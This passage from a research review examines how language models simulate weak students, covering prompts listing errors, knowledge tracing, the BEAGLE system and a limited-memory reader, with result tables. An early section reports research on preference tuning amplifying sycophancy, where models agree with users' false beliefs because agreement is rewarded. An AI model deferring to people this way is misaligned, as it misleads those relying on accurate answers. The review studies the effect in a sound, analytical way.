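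This evidence applies only indirectly to simulated students. The models were small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning. The cues pushed them towards particular wrong answers, whereas a teacher who says "try again" doesn't suggest an answer. The researchers also left out the cue closest to what a doubtful teacher might say, "Are you sure?"

Preference tuning could still add to the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same formula for the tuned model's probabilities as the worked example of 325 − 74. It shows that tuning makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often when agreeing replies earn more reward than corrections, with extra weight given to the highest rewards. Such differences in reward were common in the paper's experiments. The effect is small if the reference model almost never agrees, because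 there is little for tuning to amplify.

These studies involve users who are wrong, so a reward for accuracy works against a reward for agreement. With a simulated student, both rewards can favour the same reply, because the teacher who objects to 351 is right. In the worked example, one extra unit of reward raised the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 83% with β at 0.5. If the reference model also has a 40% chance of switching to 251 after an objection, and agreeing with the teacher earns another half unit, the probability of switching rises to 93%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rewards for such replies.

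It is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from deference, because all three comments in Do and colleagues' test implied that the answer was wrong. Do and colleagues could have added a neutral comment, such as a request to read the answer aloud, to measure how often the model corrects itself without pressure. The pressure seems to matter, because the stronger models defended their wrong answers when asked only to explain them, and Lee and colleagues' student rarely solved the check problem before tutoring. But Raphael's answer of 295 to a new question about apples looks more like ordinary problem solving than sycophancy, because the teacher had corrected nothing in that question.

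### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning could help a model check its reply against the student's profile, but it also gives the model more opportunity to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with no reasoning and with high reasoning effort. High effort slightly reduced the rate of repeated violations when the model saw only the teacher's question, but slightly increased it when the conversation was included in any of the three ways.

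Do and colleagues report that the Thinking version of Qwen3-80B flipped more often and less selectively than the Instruct version, but the difference is tiny. Both versions have an SFS of 0.01 on each dataset, and their flip rates on Malrule differ by at most two percentage points.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real middle-school students wrote at the same point in online maths tutoring. GPT-4.1, with a simple prompt to act as a student, reproduced 2.2% of the students' errors, and GPT-5 mini, with medium reasoning effort, reproduced 0.9%. Yet GPT-5 mini's wording was closer to the students', and it more often chose the same kind of move, such as answering or asking for information (57.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1).

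This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in other ways and GPT-5 mini's prompt described how its replies would be scored. Predicting the exact error a student will make next is also very hard, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulator could score. Their results still show that a simulated student can behave more naturally overall while reproducing fewer of the real student's mistakes. The prompted models also answered correctly more often than the real students did.

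### Why stronger models can look better or worse

In Xu and colleagues' replays, more capable models generally violated the profiles less often, but other studies suggest the opposite. In Balog and Bakken's reading test, the more capable model from each company scored further above the real pupils. *Take Out Your Calculators* reports that Llama-3.3-70B, which answered 92% of the maths questions correctly by itself, was relatively poor at predicting which questions real pupils would find hard.

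Do and colleagues also found that stronger models had lower SFS scores. But they measured a model's strength by its flip rate after generic feedback, and the SFS formula subtracts half of that rate, so the formula itself produces part of the relationship.

The difference may come from how much the prompt specifies. Raphael's profile includes an exact procedure for his method and instructions for how he should respond if the teacher tries to explain borrowing. A more capable model should be better at following such instructions. The reading test's prompt gave little more than a school grade, so the model had to work out which questions a fifth-grader would miss, and a more capable model finds fewer of them difficult.

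*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this explanation because it gave the same model, Qwen3.5-397B, different inputs. It compared the simulated students' accuracy with real students' on several sets of questions. The figures below are the average gap between the two groups after sorting each from the weakest student to the strongest, so 0.327 means a gap of about 33 percentage points.

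| What the model had to work with | Chinese third-grade maths | Brazilian science exam |
|---|---|---|
| A request to answer as a student | 0.327 | 0.432 |
| General written limits on knowledge and reasoning | 0.332 | 0.426 |
| A profile based on the student's earlier answers | 0.340 | 0.409 |
| The same profile, plus a prediction for each question | 0.039 | 0.169 |

With the simple request, the simulated students were too weak on the Chinese questions, getting about half right compared with 83% for real pupils, and too strong on the Brazilian ones, getting about 82% right compared with 39%. General limits and even a detailed profile hardly helped. The gap narrowed only when the model first predicted how a particular student would handle a particular question, including any specific error, and a program then turned that prediction into limits on the answer.

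So a written profile is not enough by itself. Its effect seems to depend on whether it determines the pupil's next answer. Raphael's procedure does this for every subtraction problem, while a general statement that a pupil has limited knowledge does not. This would also explain why o1 still scored 99% in Senthil Kumar and colleagues' test, where the prompt listed a weak pupil's difficulties but didn't say which problems the pupil would get wrong.

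Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite did about equally well on the reading test, but only Gemini responded much to the prompt for a below-average reader, so reading ability doesn't explain that difference. When the stronger models in Do and colleagues' test explained their wrong answers, they had evidently identified the misconception, but they still gave it up, so inferring the student's limits was not their main difficulty. Perhaps their prompt also needed an explicit instruction to keep the misconception, like the one in Raphael's profile.

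Xu and colleagues check whether a model follows a profile, whereas Balog and Bakken check whether its scores resemble those of real children. A model could follow Raphael's profile perfectly even if no real child behaved like Raphael. Comparing the models is also difficult because the replays used only GPT-5.3-chat's failures. This gave GPT-5.5 an advantage over GPT-5.3-chat, although GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had the same advantage.

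A direct test would give several models of different strengths the same questions, once with a grade label and once with a full profile. On present evidence, a stronger model is probably better when the designer can write down the faulty rule and tell the model to keep using it. A weaker model may simulate a pupil more realistically when the prompt can only name a school grade.

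## Prompts that spell out the student's errors

A prompt can specify what the student gets wrong instead of only calling the student weak. It can include a few sample mistakes, name a faulty rule or a missing skill, or summarise dozens of past answers. None of this changes the model itself, but somebody has to know the student's errors, or have records that reveal them, before writing the prompt.

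### Showing mistakes or demanding them

Adding a few sample mistakes seems to achieve little. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* tested this on 377 SAT algebra questions with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered all of them correctly when the prompt described no student. When told to act as a struggling student, it got 96.8% right, and with two worked examples added it got 96.6%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of giving examples, the simulated struggling student got 100%. Two examples can show only a couple of mistakes, and most other questions call for different ones. The examples were also simulated, because the researchers had no real students' answers.

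*Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning* (Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues, 2026) used examples in the prompt to generate whole sets of student responses. The responses reproduced some patterns in learners' behaviour but matched real students' performance only to a limited extent.

A more forceful approach is to tell the model to make a mistake but let it choose which one. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 37 introductory exercises. For each exercise, they told the models to write several programs that would compile, look like a plausible student attempt and contain exactly one logical error. In one version, the model wrote the programs directly. In another, it first described the intended error in one to three sentences. In the most elaborate version, copies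 of the model criticised and revised the programs up to four times.

The researchers compared the generated programs with 74,080 different faulty programs that real students had written for the same exercises. They converted each program into a tree that represents its structure, then counted the edits needed to turn each generated tree into the closest student tree.

| Average edits to the closest student program | Direct request | Slip described first | Criticised and revised |
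|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 39.7 | 33.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 20.4 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 87.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 93.8 | 100.6 | 80.6 |

No prompt worked best for every model. Revision more than halved the distance between Grok's programs and the students', but it made GPT-4o's programs less like the students'. The measure compares whole programs, so an unusual style counts against a model as much as an unusual error does. A model also scores as well for reproducing an error that one student made as for reproducing one that hundreds made.

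Two of the researchers then rated 401 programs without knowing who had written them. They took 83.7% of Claude's programs for a student's work. But Keramati and colleagues don't report how many of the real programs the raters attributed to students, so the raters may have said "student" most of the time. The raters also found Claude's errors more plausible than the real ones, scoring them 4.27 out of 5 on average, against 3.78.

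The types of error suggest why:

| Type of error | Students | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off-by-one error or missed edge case | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Claude mostly made neat, textbook mistakes, while students often made several at once or chose the wrong approach. Keramati and colleagues call the model an "idealized novice". Their prompt must be partly responsible, since it required exactly one error per program. They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 produced a realistic mixture of bugs only when the prompt described the common ones and how often they occur, information that someone first had to collect from students.

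### Naming what the student doesn't know

A prompt can name the confusion behind a student's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues describe Generative Students, a 2024 system that answers multiple-choice questions about user interface design. Its prompts divide the subject into knowledge components, meaning small skills or facts, and list which ones the student has mastered, hasn't learned or confuses with each other. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* reports accuracy of 85.2% on mastered components and 11.0% on confused ones. Guessing would normally score higher than 11%, so the model was evidently choosing wrong answers that fitted the confusion.

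Yet a similar list had almost no effect on the SAT questions. The prompt marked each of five algebra skills as mastered, shaky or not learned, and the model still got 96.8% right when playing the struggling student. When it instead played a teacher predicting that student's answers, accuracy fell to 86.5%, the lowest for any prompt. Even then, the errors hardly depended on the listed skills. For a student with strong basics and weak advanced algebra, the error rate was only three percentage points higher on the weak skills than on the strong one.

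Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had much more success with fraction subtraction in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. They used 15 questions that 536 middle-school students had answered. The questions drew on five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A student who can't borrow should fail 4⅓ − 1⅔ but may still manage ¾ − ¼. Each simulated student had or lacked each skill, which gives 32 possible profiles. The prompt described the student's profile in one sentence per skill.

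The best result came from Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on. Without profiles, the rank correlation between the questions' difficulty for the model and for real students was 0.24. It rose to 0.86 when all 32 profiles were equally likely, and to 0.90 when the mixture of profiles matched the real students. The typical error in estimated difficulty fell from 6.31 units on the Rasch scale to 1.30 and then 0.90. An error of 1.30 is still large. For a question that half of real students get right, it would mean predicting that 79% or 21% do.

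An exam board couldn't easily repeat the 0.90 result with new questions, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the real mixture from the same students' answers to the same questions. The 0.86 result didn't require such data. But researchers have used this set of questions for decades, so the models' training data may include analyses of it.

The result may differ from the SAT result because the skills were more specific. If a student can't borrow, it is clear which step of a subtraction should go wrong. "Linear functions" covers many steps, so the model has to choose which ones the student can't do. This would fit the earlier finding that a written profile works when it determines the next answer. But the two studies also used different models and question formats. Zhou and colleagues also had each simulated student answer all 15 questions in one response, which may have helped the model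 stay consistent.

### Giving the student's ability as a number

Some prompts give a number instead, such as "respond as a student with θ = −1.5", where θ is ability in the Rasch formula. Such a student has an 18% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 50% chance if the difficulty is −1.5. To follow the instruction, the model would need an estimate of how difficult each question is for people, which is what exam boards want to get from simulated students. The number also doesn't specify which wrong answer the student would give.

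Zhou and colleagues cite results in which a measure of how well simulated students matched their assigned θ was only 0.02 to 0.04 with prompts alone, but 0.73 to 0.77 after fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn to use the θ scale, but it doesn't seem to learn this from ordinary training.

A simple scale from 1 to 5 had slightly more effect in the SAT test. The near-expert, average and struggling students scored 98.7%, 98.4% and 89.7% respectively. The same paper reports that *PS2* (2026) found that prompted models put students in the wrong order of accuracy when there were five to seven levels.

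### Working out the errors from past work

In *Embracing Imperfection*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to infer a student's weaknesses from past work instead of having a designer write them down. Their dataset, Student_100, contains 50 Python exercises from each of 100 students. Each student completed the exercises within a week, so that their knowledge would be fairly stable. Each record includes the task, the student's code and an annotator's description of what the student did right or wrong. The model receives 40 of a student's records and simulates the other 10.

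The method first builds a knowledge graph, a network of concepts connected by relationships such as "prerequisite of" or "part of". For each past exercise, the model lists the concepts involved and marks each "Good" or "Bad" depending on whether the student made a related mistake. It then combines these marks into a summary of how well the student understands each concept. Wu and colleagues call this summary a cognitive prototype.

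For a new exercise, the model finds the five most relevant concepts in the graph and the past exercise that shares the most of them. Searching by wording could be misleading, because a task about doubling a number reads much like one about calculating a factorial, but a student may be able to do only the first. The model then uses the student's grasp of the five concepts and the matching exercise to predict whether the student will succeed and, if not, what will go wrong.

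It then writes the student's code. It produces two revised versions, scores how well each fits the prediction, and keeps the better one. It repeats this up to three times, stopping early if a version scores above 0.9 out of 1. The same model performs all of these steps.

The paper's abstract reports a "100% improvement in simulation accuracy". The figure appears to come from a test on 15 of the students, in which GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting whether a student would solve an exercise rose from 47% to 94%. It therefore measures right-or-wrong predictions, not how closely the simulated code resembles the student's. On all 100 students, the gains were smaller:

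| Correct predictions of success or failure | Best alternative prompt | Cognitive prototype |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 51% |

The alternatives were weak, and many did worse than always predicting the more common outcome, which would be right at least half the time. Llama was right only 29% of the time when it saw a randomly chosen past exercise, so reversing those predictions would have given 71%, better than its result with the prototype. GPT-4o's 89% is too high to explain this way.

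The simulated code improved less. Another model, o1-mini, rated its similarity to the student's real code from 1 to 5. Across all 100 students, GPT-4o scored 3.83, up from 3.08 with the best alternative. In the 15-student test, most of the gain came from predicting the error before writing the code. GPT-4o scored 2.70 without that step, 3.50 with it but without revision, and 3.65 with both. Human raters saw almost no benefit from revision, giving 3.70 without it and 3.75 with it.

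Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Am I?*, adapted this kind of profile to a harder task, predicting what a particular student will say next to a maths tutor. They used 1,775 tutoring conversations and 66,705 answers from 670 students on a learning platform. Whenever the real student made an error, they checked whether the simulated reply reflected the same error.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Same error as the student |
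|---|---|
| Personality traits and language ability | 7.9% |
| List of mastered and confused skills | 8.6% |
| The student's earlier answers and conversations | 9.4% |
| Profile adapted from Wu and colleagues | 10.5% |

The differences between these prompts are small compared with the variation between test runs. Duan and colleagues trained a much smaller model on real conversations, and it reached 14.9%, so the task is hard even with training.

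Their records also contain less information about errors. Wu and colleagues had each student's code and an annotator's analysis of it. Apart from what students revealed in conversation, the maths platform recorded only whether each multiple-choice answer was right. Models can also miss evidence in the records. GPT reported no recurring misconception in its profile of a student who had answered only one of three questions on squares and cubes correctly. A model that Duan and colleagues trained to write more useful profiles described the same student as unsure about the properties of square numbers.

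Models given students' histories also did poorly in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026). They barely matched a trivial baseline at predicting later answers, and they expected success too often. That test involved no role play, so the tendency to overestimate people affects models' predictions too. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* found that specialised statistical models of student knowledge predict answers better than language models do. A designer could therefore use a specialised model to predict whether a student will answer correctly and a language model only to write the reply.

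### Declaring what the simulated student knows

These methods all produce "simulated students", but they specify very different things. Yuan and colleagues ask builders to declare one of five levels, from E0 to E4. They place Generative Students at E3 themselves, and their definitions suggest these places for the other methods:

| Level | What the builder specifies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | No definite limits on the student's knowledge | "Weak student", a value of θ, the Java prompts |
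| E1, static bounded | Fixed gaps in knowledge or fixed error templates | The fraction profiles, the cognitive prototype |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | Knowledge that changes with lessons or attempts | Profiles that Duan and colleagues update from recent work |
| E3, misconception-structured | Stable wrong rules that cause the errors | Generative Students, Raphael |
| E4, calibrated or learned | Knowledge and learning both fitted to data from real students | None of these |

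The cognitive prototype has some features of E4, because it comes from real records and Wu and colleagues test its predictions on later work. But it treats the student's knowledge as fixed, while E4 also requires a realistic account of how that knowledge changes.

A checklist sets out the evidence for each level. For E1, builders must name specific things the student can't do and show where the system enforces those limits. For E3, they must show that the same misconception produces similar errors on problems with the same structure. To claim a level, they must also meet the requirements of every level below it, down to E1.

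Under this last rule, Raphael would fail the checklist at E2, even though he has an explicit misconception, as E3 requires. E2 requires a rule for updating the student's knowledge, but Raphael's designers don't want him to learn during the exercise. Generative Students, whose profiles are also fixed, would apparently fail too. It would make more sense to declare separately whether a student has misconceptions and whether it learns.

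The levels also describe a design, not how well it works. Raphael's profile states his faulty rule exactly, and he still sometimes breaks it.

### Displaying a mistake or predicting one

If a designer gives Raphael his faulty rule, we learn nothing new about children from his answer of 351 to 325 − 74, because the designer predicted the mistake and the model did the arithmetic. Older simulated students with hand-written rules could do this too.

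This objection applies fully to named misconceptions, but less to skill profiles. Zhou and colleagues told the model which skills a student lacked, but it still had to work out which questions required them, so the 0.86 correlation is evidence that it made real predictions about the questions. The objection largely fails for the cognitive prototype, because the model has to infer the student's weaknesses. What matters there is the accuracy of the predictions, which was good for GPT-4o on a week of annotated Python exercises and poor for GPT-5.4 in maths conversations.

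For some purposes, a simulated student only has to display a known mistake. In HypoCompass, another system that Yuan and colleagues describe, programming students practise debugging by helping a simulated classmate whose code contains a deliberate bug. Students who used it did 12% better on a later debugging test than a comparison group. The bug has to be realistic, but it doesn't have to be one that a particular student would write.

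Trainee teachers can practise on a misconception their instructor has chosen, provided the simulated pupil keeps it after feedback. Supplying the error in the prompt also helps when testing whether an automated tutor can diagnose mistakes, because the tester knows the correct diagnosis.

Prompts that spell out the student's errors are not enough to estimate how common an error is, because the designer decides how many simulated students make it. A prompt that lists only known misconceptions also cannot reveal the unexpected ways in which students will misread a new exam question.

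## Systems that withhold information from the model

Even when a prompt carefully describes a student's weaknesses, the model still has everything it needs to answer correctly. Some researchers therefore build a system of restrictions around the model, without changing the model itself. The system can withhold something the right answer depends on, such as the passage in a reading test or the error message from a failed program. Alternatively, a program outside the model can decide whether the student gets a question wrong, so the model only has to write the answer.

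BEAGLE, the system in the paper that named competency bias, combines the two. Wang and colleagues built it to simulate students writing short Python programs, mostly about physics.

### How BEAGLE controls a simulated programmer

Each run lasts up to 30 steps. At each step, a controller outside the language model chooses what the student does. The student is in one of four phases: planning, enacting (trying things without much thought), monitoring or reflecting. Within a phase, the student writes new code, debugs existing code or checks results.

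The controller draws these choices at random, with probabilities that Wang and colleagues estimated from nine recorded sessions of real students. For example, weaker students who were debugging while monitoring their progress kept debugging 87% of the time, compared with 40% for stronger students.

The controller is a semi-Markov model, so it draws the length of each phase separately from choosing the next phase. In an ordinary Markov model, the student would have the same chance of leaving a phase at every step, which would limit how much the lengths could vary. The weaker students' enacting phases varied 42% more than such a model allows, because some students moved on quickly while others got stuck. The controller can also interrupt a phase to make the student ask for help or drift off task.

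A second component estimates which skills the student has, using Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. This method treats each skill as either mastered or not, and keeps a running probability L that the student has mastered it. In BEAGLE, L starts at 0.10. The chance of a slip is 0.05, the chance of a lucky guess is 0.20, and the chance of learning the skill from one step of practice is 0.25. After a correct step, the method first revises L in the light of the evidence, then allows for learning:

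revised L = L × (1 − slip) / [L × (1 − slip) + (1 − L) × guess]

new L = revised L + (1 − revised L) × chance of learning

After a correct first step, the revised value of L is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.18), or about 0.35. Learning then raises it to 0.51. After a wrong first step, L would fall to 0.007 and then rise to 0.26, because the method assumes that students also learn from failed attempts.

BEAGLE puts these estimates in the model's prompt as text. It treats a skill as unknown when L is below 0.3 and as mastered when L reaches 0.7. A second correct step brings L to 0.87, so a skill can go from unknown to mastered in two correct steps, which seems fast for a novice. Wang and colleagues took the four values from earlier research and did not fit them to their own students. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* describes using hand-picked values as "guesswork at best".

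BEAGLE also blocks some skills completely. L stays at 0.10 for a blocked skill no matter how much the student practises, and the prompt tells the model that the student has never heard of the concept and cannot use it. Only a hint from a simulated tutor removes the block, and L then rises to 0.51.

During enacting phases, BEAGLE also hides error messages, showing the model only that its program failed. It doesn't run new code until the student starts debugging or checking that code.

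Finally, BEAGLE splits the work between a planner and a coder, which are the same model with different prompts. The planner writes a goal, a state of mind and an instruction, and the coder then writes the program and the student's thoughts. The coder can see the existing code and any error message the system hasn't hidden, but its task is to carry out the instruction, even if the plan is bad. Wang and colleagues argue that a model doing both jobs at once would correct its own deliberate mistakes.

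Some of these restrictions are much firmer than others. The model can't read a hidden error message, though it may find the bug by studying the code. A skill is blocked only by an instruction in the prompt, which the model can ignore, just as Raphael sometimes ignored his faulty subtraction rule.

### One faulty program

In one exercise, students simulate a block sliding down a ramp. The block's acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of the ramp and μ is the coefficient of friction. With no skills blocked, the simulated student used Python's maths library and got the formula right.

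When Wang and colleagues blocked the library, a simulated student with the stronger profile replaced the sine of an angle with the angle in degrees divided by 90, and the cosine with one minus that. For a 30-degree ramp with a friction coefficient of 0.2, its program gives an acceleration of 2.0 metres per second squared, but the correct value is 3.2. A simulated student with the weaker profile guessed values from the expected outputs.

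Under BEAGLE's rules, such a mistake could survive for many steps. The system doesn't run the program while the student is still writing, so nothing reveals the mistake until the program runs and fails its tests. If the student is in an enacting phase, the system tells the model only that there was an error. The planner might then attribute the error to the friction term, and the coder would change that term even though it was correct. In a reflecting phase, the model would receive the full error message, but the prompt would still forbid the library until the student asked for help and got a hint about it.

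The program also shows that the restriction is incomplete. Comments in the code call the sine function "probably off for large angles" and the cosine function "also linear, also wrong". A novice who believed in this workaround would not write these comments. They resemble Raphael's remark about his own subtraction error, which counted as metacognition leakage. Wang and colleagues consider the workaround authentic novice reasoning, but they don't compare it with a program by a real student who lacked the same knowledge.

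### More failures and more repeated errors

Wang and colleagues ran each system 50 times on an exercise about a moving particle, using Gemini 2.0 Flash for the systems that need a language model. These are some of the results:

| | Solved | Average steps | Error recurrence | Realism (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 100% | 6 | 7.8% | 1.18 |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 7 | 26.4% | 1.08 |
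| Prompt with examples (few-shot) | 60% | 22 | 56.7% | 1.74 |
| Few-shot prompt plus BEAGLE's phases | 22% | 28 | 75.0% | 1.64 |
| SimStudent, which uses explicit rules | 0% | 30 | 92.0% | 1.00 |
| BEAGLE | 10% | 29 | 86.2% | 2.44 |

BEAGLE clearly stops the model from solving the exercise in a few efficient steps, but the few-shot rows show that prompts alone can achieve much of this. With examples and a description of the phases, the model came within 12 percentage points of BEAGLE on both solve rate and error recurrence. The description achieved little without the examples. When Wang and colleagues added it to the step-by-step reasoning prompt, the model still solved the exercise in 90% of runs.

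Error recurrence is the share of error types in a run that occur at least twice. If a student gets one TypeError and two NameErrors, the score is 50%. The score depends partly on the length of the run, since a student who finishes in six steps has few chances to repeat an error. It is also a loose measure of misconceptions, because two NameErrors may have unrelated causes.

Wang and colleagues do not report real students' solve rate or error recurrence. They call BEAGLE's 86.2% error recurrence realistic because it lies between the scores for the plain prompt and SimStudent, but both of those are also simulators. If real students' error recurrence were 40%, the plain prompt would be closer to them than BEAGLE is, and the few-shot prompt would be closer still.

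The BEAGLE evaluation compares how real and simulated students divide their time, using 23 other recorded sessions. Real students spent 54.4% of their recorded episodes writing code and 45.6% debugging. BEAGLE's KL divergence from this split was 0.31, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative and 3.82 for the plain prompt.

These figures exaggerate the difference. The labels for the real sessions cover only writing and debugging, whereas simulated students can also check results. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation assumes real students check results one time in ten billion. A simulator that spent a sixth of its steps checking would score above 3 even if it divided the rest of its time exactly as students do. A separate measure of how often and how persistently students debug doesn't have this problem. The plain prompt scored 0.09 on it and BEAGLE scored 0.02, where zero is a perfect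 match.

### Which parts of BEAGLE matter

To find out what each component contributes, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Error recurrence | KL divergence | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.2% | 0.31 | 2.44 |
| No knowledge tracing | 90.2% | 0.26 | 2.33 |
| No semi-Markov controller | 83.2% | 6.81 | 2.38 |
| No interruptions for help or drifting off task | 91.0% | 0.27 | 2.54 |
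| Planner and coder merged | 65.3% | 0.32 | 1.88 |

Merging the planner and the coder had the largest effect on error recurrence and realism. Without the controller, the simulated students divided their time very differently, though the checking problem inflates the figure of 6.81. Removing knowledge tracing changed little, and errors recurred slightly more often without it, so tracking what the student knows doesn't seem to cause the student's failures.

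Wang and colleagues did not test the system with only the hidden error messages restored. Their evidence for blocked skills is the ramp example. We therefore can't tell how much either restriction contributes to the main results.

A language model produced the realism scores. It agreed fairly well with two human raters, but it was compared with them on only 30 runs, all from BEAGLE. It was also told to look for behaviors that BEAGLE's prompts request, such as expressing uncertainty and discovering bugs only by running the code. A high score therefore partly shows that the model simulating the student followed those prompts.

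The human test is more independent. Seventy-one people each watched 12 recordings of programs changing over time, half of them real, and judged whether each came from a student or an AI. They were right 52.8% of the time, close to chance. They recognized 62.2% of the real recordings, but also judged 56.6% of the simulated ones to be real. Graduate students and professionals did no better than beginners.

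People found it very hard to tell BEAGLE's code from a student's. But the recordings did not include the students' written thoughts, which might have made the simulated students easier to identify. Wang and colleagues also processed the simulated programs to look as if someone had typed them gradually. The participants saw no recordings from the plain prompt or any other simulator, so the test doesn't show whether BEAGLE's restrictions made its code harder to identify.

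### Stronger models still solve the exercises

Wang and colleagues also tested the same BEAGLE restrictions with different models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the simulated students solved the particle exercise in 10% of runs. This rose to 52% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88% with Gemini 3 Flash, while error recurrence fell from 86.2% to 77.3% and then 65.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they solved it in 70% of runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some competency bias remains in the strongest models, and suggest stricter restrictions for more capable ones.

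The same weakness appears in the ramp exercise. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, BEAGLE's students solved it in 63% of 30 runs. CoderAgent, an earlier simulator with a memory inspired by a theory of human thinking, solved it in 60%. Errors recurred at similar rates, 82% for BEAGLE and 75% for CoderAgent.

In a further experiment of 440 runs, Wang and colleagues varied the controller's settings independently of how the student was told to talk. Students with the weaker settings spent 42.5% of their time enacting, compared with 18.4% for the stronger settings, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they solved the exercise. Students told to sound strategic used more than three times as many words expressing certainty as those told to sound confused. As with the weak-student prompts, the change of voice hardly affected accuracy, with the strategic students solving 13.6% of exercises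 and the confused ones 12.7%.

One purpose of such students is to test tutors. Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of tutor with no tutor, using ten runs of each. Solve rates ranged from 20% to 50%, and the rate without a tutor was 30%. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### A reader who remembers four facts

Balog and Bakken use a simpler and stricter method for the Norwegian reading test. They give the model the passage and ask it to extract at most four facts while playing a young reader who can't remember everything. They then delete the passage and ask the model to answer each question from those facts alone. The limit of four comes from psychological research on how many items adults can hold in working memory. Children of 10 or 11 can hold about as many or slightly fewer.

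This single-pass reader chooses its facts before seeing the questions. Balog and Bakken also tested a scanning reader, which sees one question at a time and extracts at most two facts that seem relevant to that question. As with the single-pass reader, they delete the passage before it answers.

For example, one question is what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve to wish for love, with yellow, red and green as the options. If none of the four facts mentions underwear, the single-pass reader has to guess. It may still choose red, because deleting the passage removes the stated answer but not the model's general knowledge that people associate red with love.

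The table compares both readers with the ordinary fifth-grade prompt. The gap is the difference between the simulated and real pupils' average accuracy, in percentage points. The correlation measures how closely question difficulty for the simulated pupils matches question difficulty for the real ones.

| | Gap: ordinary prompt | Gap: single-pass | Gap: scanning | Correlation: ordinary prompt | Correlation: single-pass | Correlation: scanning |
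|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.455 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 0.326 | 0.377 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 0.315 | 0.355 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.397 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.454 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.285 |

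For Llama-3.3-70B, the single-pass reader cuts the gap from 0.279 to 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.026 difference between the two halves of the real pupils. The spread of scores also becomes much more realistic, with the divergence from the real pupils' scores falling from 0.679 to 0.093.

But the single-pass reader is still poor at predicting which questions children find hard. Its correlation with real difficulty is 0.301 for Llama, compared with 0.895 between the two halves of the real pupils. Random guessing scores 0.409, which is higher than the single-pass reader scores with any of the six models.

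The scanning reader matches the pupils more closely than the single-pass reader on which questions are hard, but it still scores more than 22 points above them on average. This trade-off probably arises because the scanning reader can look for the fact it needs. It tends to fail when a question requires several facts, and children find many of those questions hard too. The single-pass reader also fails on any detail it happened to drop, even one that most children would find easily.

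Changing the number of facts doesn't remove the trade-off. When Balog and Bakken let the single-pass reader keep more facts, its scores moved away from the pupils' scores, but its correlation with real difficulty stayed the same or rose.

### Forgetting at random

It might seem that the single-pass reader works because the model chooses the facts a child would remember. Balog and Bakken tested this by asking the model for 12 important facts and keeping four of them at random. For Llama, the accuracy gap was then 0.4 points and the correlation with real difficulty was 0.304. For Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, the figures were 3.0 points and 0.316. These results are about as good as those for facts the model chose itself, so the amount of information lost seems to matter more than which facts are lost. (The 12 facts were all ones the model considered important, so the test doesn't show what would happen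 if the reader remembered trivial details.)

This result makes it harder to interpret the reader as a model of a child's memory. Balog and Bakken claim only that limiting the amount of information makes the results more realistic. Real children also misremember facts and miss the point of a text, whereas the model stores accurate paraphrases.

Still, losing facts at random works better than randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones. Losing facts gave a rank correlation with real difficulty of 0.27 for Llama and 0.26 for Gemini, while changing answers gave almost none. A question that depends on several facts is more likely to become unanswerable when facts are lost at random, so the errors partly depend on the questions.

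For Gemini, the earlier prompt for a below-average reader did almost as well. It matched the order of difficulty slightly better than the single-pass reader (rank correlation 0.295), but its average score was further from the pupils'. That prompt also needed a target score, whereas Balog and Bakken chose the memory limit without using the pupils' answers.

Every simulated pupil has the same memory limit, so the system can't show how well a question discriminates between strong and weak readers.

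### Deciding the answer before the model writes

*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* introduces the Stochastic Student Knowledge Graph (SSKG), a method that takes the decision to make a mistake away from the model completely. With help from language models, the researchers extracted 864 small facts and procedures from an algebra textbook. They then listed the ones needed for each of 379 SAT questions, and gave every simulated student a probability of having mastered each fact or procedure.

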